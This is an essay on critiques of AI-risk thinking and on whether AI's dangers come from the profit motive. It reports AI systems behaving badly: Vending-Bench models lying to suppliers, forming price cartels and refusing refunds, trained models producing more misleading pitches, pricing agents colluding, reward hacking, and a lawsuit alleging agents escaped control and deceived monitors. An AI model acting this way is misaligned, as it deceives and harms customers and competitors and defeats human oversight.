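Joe Benton also quit, leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR. He wrote that humanity might not survive the arrival of machines smarter than any person (Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). In July, before any of these resignations, more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs had signed a letter asking for ways to slow down automated AI development.

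In his letter, Bengio asks researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He admits there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also describes a temptation that Cegłowski overlooked. For years Bengio played down the danger because he loved his work and couldn't face the thought that it might do harm, and this disbelief kept him building AI.

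Coxon told *Time*, in an interview that Bengio quotes, that his colleagues stayed in their jobs because of "a kind of fatalism". They accepted that the race was happening, kept their heads down and tried to make their own part of it safe. That doesn't sound much like wanting to rule the world, but it could have the same result, since a company needs far more people who go along with its plans than people with that ambition.

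The departures also change the companies. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are very worried and half of them leave, the worried share of the staff falls from 30% to about 18%. If this continued, the labs could end up looking like Cegłowski's caricature because the cautious people had left, even if the belief had made most people more cautious. This doesn't seem to have happened at Anthropic so far. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, said, speaking for himself, that the more senior the employee, the more worried they are.

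A few believers fit Cegłowski's description very well. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in the fall of 2026 that the industry needed to slow down. But OpenAI had told reporters that it began training a much more powerful model on August 28, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

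Even Bengio has a nonprofit, LawZero, that is developing AI he says won't scheme against people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he hopes for billions more. Bengio calls this "running our own race". LawZero has no shareholders, and its aim is quite different from Altman's, but a reader of Cegłowski would recognize the idea that a small group must gather enormous resources to save everyone.

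### Szilárd's temperament

MIRI agreed with Cegłowski that treating people as pawns is dangerous, but saw no sign that people interested in AI safety do it more than other programmers. It added that nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear security by judging the temperament of Leo Szilárd, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That is correct as far as it goes, since Szilárd's character had no effect on how explosive uranium is.

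But Szilárd is an awkward example for MIRI. In 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He feared the weapon, and his warning helped start the American project that built it. Germany gave up on a serious bomb program in 1942, yet the Americans carried on. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to race against, he left Los Alamos, but hardly anyone else did.

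We can't judge from the temperament of the people involved whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, but their temperament may affect whether one exists and who controls it. MIRI's reply defends the research but mostly doesn't examine the researchers' behavior. MIRI also hoped that, with luck, AI safety would in ten years feel like normal research rather than heroism. Almost ten years later, many people do it as an ordinary salaried job, while their employers tell the Security Council that the world is in danger.

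Fear of superintelligence helped create at least OpenAI and Anthropic, and it gave people who already wanted power a reason to seek it that is hard to argue with. But it has also led people to resign, protest and ask for a halt, so the record doesn't support Cegłowski's broader claim that believers in general come to act like the machine they imagine.

### Fixing the drains

Cegłowski ended his talk with the saying that if everyone contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains, many people will die of cholera. By drains he meant surveillance, careless automated systems and people using AI to exploit others. He imagined the physicists of 1945 worrying so much about setting fire to the atmosphere that they forgot they were also making nuclear weapons. He said that people under communism had heard a similar excuse, that everything was broken because the authorities had to fix the world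 first.

Chiang thought friendly AI was simply "more fun to think about" than regulating industry, much as planning for a zombie apocalypse is more fun than working on global warming. He didn't think the warnings about AI were a plot, mainly because Zuckerberg wasn't making them.

That evidence is weaker now. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By Chiang's own test, the theory of a deliberate ploy deserves another look, but it still fits the facts poorly. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to an American regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep its employees from reporting safety risks, which would be odd for a company trying to frighten the public. Frightening people also invites regulation. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'*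 (2026) mentions attempts by lawmakers to suspend AI development until there is federal oversight.

Companies can also use the distraction argument. As Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg said that speculative predictions should not crowd out present problems with AI. He may have been sincere, but a company that sells AI now would also prefer that lawmakers not ask where the technology is heading.

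The story of superintelligence can distract people without anyone intending it to. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The editors argued that doomsday talk encourages a race between countries and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion. Two political scientists have tested the simplest version of the worry, that such talk distracts ordinary readers from present risks.

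### What alarming headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't fit them to the results.

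The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophe. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, another about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in *The New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each outcome would matter if it happened.

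The catastrophe headlines worked. Compared with the control group, people who read them rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these readers had been distracted, their ratings of present harms should have gone down. Here are the changes for present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
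|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so three or four would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed the threshold. A fall that large would also be hard to reconcile with the third experiment's estimate, which has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. Of the increases, only the 0.18-point rise in the first experiment still passed the threshold after the correction.

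Participants in every group also considered present harms more likely than catastrophes. This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, saying that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments can't support such a general conclusion, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. People who rate two dangers as equally serious also still have to divide their time between them when campaigning.

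Hoes made a more careful claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

### Lawmakers and foundations

A senator with one free afternoon for AI might spend it on the risk of extinction, regardless of what voters think about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that experiments count against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites other researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

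Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little sign of distraction in what politicians had done. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but the laws are public and readers can check them.

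Newsom's later record points the same way. In 2025 he signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and two weeks later he signed another on companion chatbots. Chiang had asked why Facebook wouldn't sell a version without advertisements. Meta began selling one in Europe in November 2023, in response to European privacy rules. The British government held a summit largely about extreme AI risks that same month, but European regulators had evidently kept their attention on everyday problems.

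The British summit is the best example on the other side, because it gave most of its attention to extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits discuss global warming more than local air pollution. On the day the summit opened, ten American foundations announced plans to give more than $200 million to efforts centered largely on AI's present effects. That makes a collapse in funding unlikely, though the foundations might have given more, or sooner, if extinction had not been in the news.

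The same difficulty affects any count of news stories or searches. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles about AI one year, 40 of them about present harms and 10 about extinction. The next year they print 300, with 90 about present harms and 60 about extinction. Coverage of present harms has more than doubled, but its share has fallen from 40% to 30%, so the two sides can cite the same figures as evidence of growth or of distraction. To settle the question, we would need to know how many articles about present harms would have appeared without the extinction stories. Swoboda and colleagues point out that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, which rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss. They accept that there may be some distraction.

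MIRI expected attention to one danger to bring more attention to related ones. That is plausible when a scandal makes people curious about a whole industry, but less so when a legislature has time for only one AI bill. Extinction may also have held too little public interest to draw much attention away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction had not mobilized people for long, whereas concern rose when campaigners talked about jobs, relationships and mental health. That could be changing, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, described a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon resigned, much larger than anything the earlier studies could have captured.

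The evidence therefore goes against the distraction claim for newspaper readers, and there is little evidence for it among lawmakers and foundations. But Cegłowski was mainly complaining about the people who run the technology industry, and nobody has done the experiment on them. An individual researcher does face a trade-off, since she can't spend the same ten years on both superintelligence and unfair hiring software. Whether present-day problems get less attention as a result depends on what she would have done otherwise, and in Silicon Valley in 2016 she might well have been working on advertisements.

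## Whether the danger would remain without the profit motive

In 2017 Chiang was writing mainly about technologists and what they had projected onto a machine. Over the next six years he extended his claim to everyone's fears, and eventually to AI itself. In a spring 2021 interview, excerpted in The Ezra Klein Show's *Ted Chiang* (2022), the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about the worry that a superintelligence would kill us all. Chiang replied that most fears about AI, and about technology in general, are "best understood as fears about capitalism", because people are afraid that companies will use a new machine to cut costs and put them out of work. He thought we would fear any technology much less if the whole world worked like Denmark, with universal health care, child care for everyone and maybe a basic income.

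Klein asked about extinction, but Chiang answered mostly about unemployment. A Danish safety net protects people who lose their jobs, but it wouldn't help much against a machine that covered Denmark in strawberry fields. Chiang changed the subject because he expected software to advance slowly from the level of an amoeba to that of an ant, a mouse and a dog. Long before it could threaten anyone, he said, people would be making it suffer, as they do with animals. A safety net wouldn't remove that danger either, since Denmark's hasn't stopped the country from raising about five times as many pigs a year as it has people.

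Chiang went further in a May 2023 *New Yorker* essay, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", which the security expert Bruce Schneier recommended in Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023). Executives who want to lay people off can hire McKinsey, a management consultancy, and then say they followed expert advice. Chiang thought AI already gave them a similar excuse, that "the algorithm" had decided. He still doubted that an AI would develop its own goals and stop people from turning it off. The doomsday he feared was "A.I.-supercharged corporations destroying the environment and the working class", in a passage that idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024) reproduces.

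The essay's best argument concerns an AI that works perfectly. Chiang imagines software that is entirely obedient and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions, the kind many AI researchers hope to build. A company could still use it to do as much harm as McKinsey has. Building a kinder version wouldn't solve the problem, he argues, because big companies would buy whichever one did more for their shareholders. A system can therefore do exactly what its owner wants and still be misaligned with people in general. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, similarly argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI will gradually corrode democracy if it works as intended, with no malfunction or malicious user.

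### Denmark as a test

Denmark is an odd example of a world without capitalism. It has large profit-seeking companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. It stands out mainly for how it treats people who lose out. A Dane with unemployment insurance can receive up to 90% of their former pay, subject to a cap, for up to two years. Chiang's question therefore combines a strong safety net with a change in what companies are for. He used "capitalism" to mean that people with money profit from the work of others, and in particular that wealth is collecting in fewer and fewer hands, rather than to mean buying and selling.

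To turn his question into a test, suppose that public-spirited owners controlled AI in a country with Danish benefits. They want to do good and have no shareholders, but they know no more about AI than today's companies do. For each fear, we can ask whether AI would do serious harm under profit-seeking owners, and whether it would under these owners:

| | Harmful under public-spirited owners | Mostly harmless under public-spirited owners |
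|---|---|---|
| **Harmful under profit-seeking owners** | Reward hacking, loss of control, concentrated power | Poverty from job loss, surveillance for advertising |
| **Mostly harmless under profit-seeking owners** | Surveillance by a welfare agency | Better weather forecasts |

Job loss is Chiang's strongest case. A translator replaced by software loses her income, and in a country that ties health insurance to employment, she also risks losing her coverage. Even in a country that doesn't, she may miss the work itself, which no benefit can replace.

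Removing the profit motive would end some surveillance but not all of it, because companies and governments watch people for different reasons. Without advertising, nobody would need to know which shoes you looked at last night. But a welfare state would still have to decide who qualifies for benefits, which can give it a reason to check who lives with you, something a company that pays no benefits has little reason to do. In 2024 Amnesty International reported that the Danish benefits agency used up to 60 algorithms to pick out people for fraud investigations, including one meant to find claimants who only pretended to live alone.

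Concentrated power could go in either column of the top row. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores an unlikely but terrible outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Public-spirited owners could share the gains and submit to elections, but they would still hold the power, and their successors might be less public-spirited.

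Reward hacking would remain without the profit motive because it comes from scoring a system on something slightly different from what people want. OpenAI was still a nonprofit with nothing to sell when its boat-racing program went around in circles collecting points. The risk of losing control would remain for a similar reason. If a machine's goal conflicts with being corrected, the conflict exists whether a ministry or a hedge fund is trying to correct it. The owners' motives still affect how long they test the machine and whether they listen to warnings, so they could greatly change the odds of harm.

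Chiang later gave a reason not to rely too heavily on thought experiments about places like Denmark. In the 2023 essay he complained that AI developers recommend a universal basic income as the answer to unemployment when no such income exists. Toxic waste would be harmless in a world with a machine that turned it into food, he wrote, but it is not harmless in ours. We can use the test to identify what causes a danger, but not to assure a translator in Ohio that she has nothing to worry about.

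### Flattery, Switzerland and China

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), Schneier draws a similar distinction. He quotes Chiang's 2021 remark and argues that society's choices about the technology are separate from its choices about the system around it. He imagines an AI assistant that could give a doctor more time with each patient, or could lead her managers to give her five times as many patients and fire four of her colleagues. Because the software is the same in both cases, he blames the market for the bad outcome.

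Schneier lists AI that mixes up facts or falls for stupid tricks among the technological problems, and puts energy costs, environmental damage and the taking of publishers' content on the capitalist side. This division works well until he gets to flattery. He calls chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear a technological problem, but in the same paragraph he says that developers choose to train models that please users. If companies make that choice because pleased users come back, flattery looks at least as much like a capitalist problem as energy costs do.

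The Denmark test gives a less clear result for flattery. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A public library that trained a chatbot on readers' ratings would probably also get one that flatters, even if it didn't want to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT far too flattering, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. So the flattery starts in the training method, but the owner's motives affect how much of it remains, since a library would have less to lose than a company by removing it.

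Schneier's examples of other systems are also less clear than he suggests. He contrasts expensive American models with the smaller, cheaper ones that Chinese developers give away, and credits a different political and economic system. But those developers include Alibaba, which has shareholders, and DeepSeek, which a hedge fund started. Their models may be cheaper because American export controls have limited their supply of chips, a factor Schneier also mentions. Apertus, a model built by Swiss public institutions, is a better example. Its developers used a public supercomputer and renewable hydropower, and Schneier says they checked that their data was licensed for AI. A public body can therefore avoid several of the problems he attributes to capitalism. But Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models, so it isn't evidence of whether a public laboratory would keep better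 control of a very powerful one.

He opposes pausing AI research, and wants governments to tax AI profits, enforce antitrust law and make companies responsible to more than their main shareholders. These are sensible answers to job loss and monopoly. But if the risk of losing control of AI would remain under good owners, reducing it may still require slowing research.

### Whales and fallout

Many powerful organizations have done great harm without seeking profit. After the Second World War, Soviet whaling fleets secretly killed around 180,000 more whales than they reported. The Soviet Union had little use for many of the products, and crews threw away much of what they caught. But the state plan rewarded crews for the size of the catch, and each good year could raise the next year's target. The fleets had no shareholders, yet they were as close to a real paperclip maximizer as anything Chiang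 found in Silicon Valley.

A state developer can also be harder to hold to account. The American government tested nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada in the 1950s, and people living downwind later sued over cancers they blamed on the fallout. In 1984 a judge found for some of them. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law protected the government from such claims, a protection a company running the tests would not have had. The victims had to wait until Congress passed a compensation program in 1990.

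Nonprofits have a different weakness, which is funding. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit arm because it needed more money for computers than donors would give. A nonprofit that stays small can keep its principles, but somebody else will probably own the leading system. A public-spirited developer with enough money could take longer over testing than a company in a race. But it might end up racing a foreign government, as the builders of the atomic bomb believed they were.

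### Why the blame adds up to more than 100%

The two kinds of problem are hard to separate because a disaster may need both. Suppose a new AI has a 20% chance of a dangerous flaw. A company with rivals close behind would release a flawed system half the time, despite warning signs, while a public laboratory would do so one time in ten. The risk of disaster is then 10% for the company and 2% for the laboratory.

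On these numbers, removing the profit motive would eliminate four-fifths of the danger, though the remaining 2% would still be a dreadful risk to take with everyone's lives. Repairing the flaw would eliminate all the danger. These shares add up to more than 100% because either change would prevent many of the same disasters. Chiang could reasonably attribute most of the danger to capitalism, and an engineer could just as reasonably attribute all of it to the flaw.

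The profit motive can also create the flaw. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, to win over an audience. A model wrote competing sales pitches for a real product. Another AI, playing 20 customers, chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In one version, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The title comes from an essay by Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that makes everyone worse off.

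The researchers then had a further AI check new messages against the original facts. These are the results for models that had learned from the audience's thoughts as well as its choices:

| Model and task | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading or false messages before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
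| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Five of the six got worse, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

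The effect is less dramatic than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain raised deception by 5.7%. The 14% rise was also from a low starting rate, and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, education and income instead of by short biographies, false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average, though misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric did.

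The experiment's election results matter most for the Denmark test. An AI trained to win votes for a candidate may learn bad behavior even if no one profits. The same could happen if a health ministry trained a model to get as many people as possible to click on its vaccination advice. The experiment is therefore evidence against rewarding AI for winning people over, whether the reason is profit, as it most often is, or something else.

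### A year in the vending business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in business, has come closer to trying out Chiang's corporation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and only the money in its account at the end counts. The model starts with $500. In a related "arena" game, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares how much the models earned with how they behaved:

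| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

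Lying sometimes saved money. Opus 5.5 was buying soda at $1.35 and told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00. But Astra, the most profitable model in the table, was also the honest one. Chiang assumed that companies would always prefer a ruthless AI because it would make them more money. Here, a company would have made about $1,000 less by choosing GPT-6 Sol over Astra.

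All five models had the same goal, so the goal alone can't explain their conduct. Their training must have made much of the difference, and companies decide how to train them. One simulated business is weak evidence about real ones, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* points out. A real supplier might also have checked the $1.00 story.

Overpricing by AI agents may be harder to fix than lying. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes pricing agents that kept prices above the competitive level, at about $1.67 on average, when their only instruction was to maximize profit. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid collusion, the average price rose to $1.90 and profits fell. Competition law mostly targets agreements between people, so it may not apply to agents that settle on high prices without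 an agreement. High prices don't prove a cartel, though. According to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a real cartel needs members who would punish a rival for undercutting them, and agents may also keep prices high because they have misread the market. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment in which only strict enforcement of rules curbed collusion, but notes that such experiments often involve just two agents.

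AI agents aren't yet very good at running real companies. At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs gave three leading models $1,000 for each of 15 online businesses and left them to run the businesses alone for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 per business, but it sold nothing. Few human founders make a profit in their first three days either, but for now an AI-supercharged corporation needs people to run it.

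### When nobody needs the workers

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Companies need them to work and to buy things. In the United States, wages and other pay for work have made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If that dependence ended, even Denmark might not keep serving its people as well as it does now.

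AI could take over these roles one at a time. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. As wages shrank, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. People might remain comfortable but lose their influence, or AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities. This could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked, as Chiang's software does, and never deceived anyone.

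One remedy is to tax the AI companies and share the money, roughly as in Chiang's example of Denmark. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem to the state. Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 kroner from people's work and spending, and a general strike cuts that in half. The strike costs the government 40 kroner, so it has to listen. If AI companies later supply 90 of every 100 kroner, the same strike costs it only five. The government would then have less reason to listen to its citizens, who would now depend on it for their income.

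Some oil states work like this. Their rulers live on oil money, tax their people little and give them little say in return. But Norway also has a great deal of oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was a stable democracy with strong unions and a capable civil service before it found the oil. So a country can apparently live off a resource and keep serving its people if it already has good institutions. However, Norway still needs its people to teach its children and drill its wells, and nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it doesn't need its people for anything.

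*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks more plausible than it did when Kulveit and colleagues published, but the argument also depends on voters not intervening for years while they still have the power to do so.

This scenario is the closest that research on AI risk comes to Chiang's doomsday, and the profit motive drives much of it. But governments would also replace people to keep up with rival governments, so a world of public-spirited states that didn't trust one another might reach the same outcome more slowly.

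### Auditors and a lawsuit

In the McKinsey essay, Chiang borrowed two strategies from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright: taming capitalism, which roughly means government regulation, and resisting it through unions and activism. The United States twice tried something like taming in the fall of 2026.

On September 29 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On December 3 the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the standards exist. The accord's use of audits and internal controls, both familiar tools of corporate governance, assumes that a well-run company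 will build safer AI. That is plausible, but even a well-run company may not know how to make a model stop cheating. Because the commitments are voluntary, the accord also relies on the companies whose incentives Chiang distrusted.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a harder line. On November 16 he sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). He says the company deceived the public about safety and developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, making it a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026). The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80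 times during testing and then obstructed the state's investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

Bonta describes models that cheat, ignore instructions and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. Those are technical faults, but he is suing over the company's decision to keep building such models without better protection. If he wins, companies will find it much harder to avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm, an excuse Chiang compares to blaming consultants such as McKinsey.

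OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In terms of the Denmark test, OpenAI is claiming that the problem is technological. The labs' shared experience is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because nearly all of them are profit-seeking companies or belong to one, so the profit motive could still be the cause. The nonprofit's boat race is better evidence for OpenAI's side, though a boat going in circles is much less serious than a break-in.

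Having to give up profits may not be enough to change a company's behavior, just as a pollution tax fails when polluters can often avoid paying it. If the state wins only one case in four, it would have to collect more than four times what the company gained by skipping a precaution to deter it from doing so. A judge could also order better containment, which would help even if nobody had profited from the lack of it.

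The accord and the lawsuit treat AI risk largely as a matter of how companies behave, as Chiang wanted. But they address the danger he found less convincing, machines that get out of control, and not the one he cared about most. An AI could pass every audit, stay inside its sandbox and still put a thousand clerks out of work, and the clerks would have no grounds for complaint under either one.
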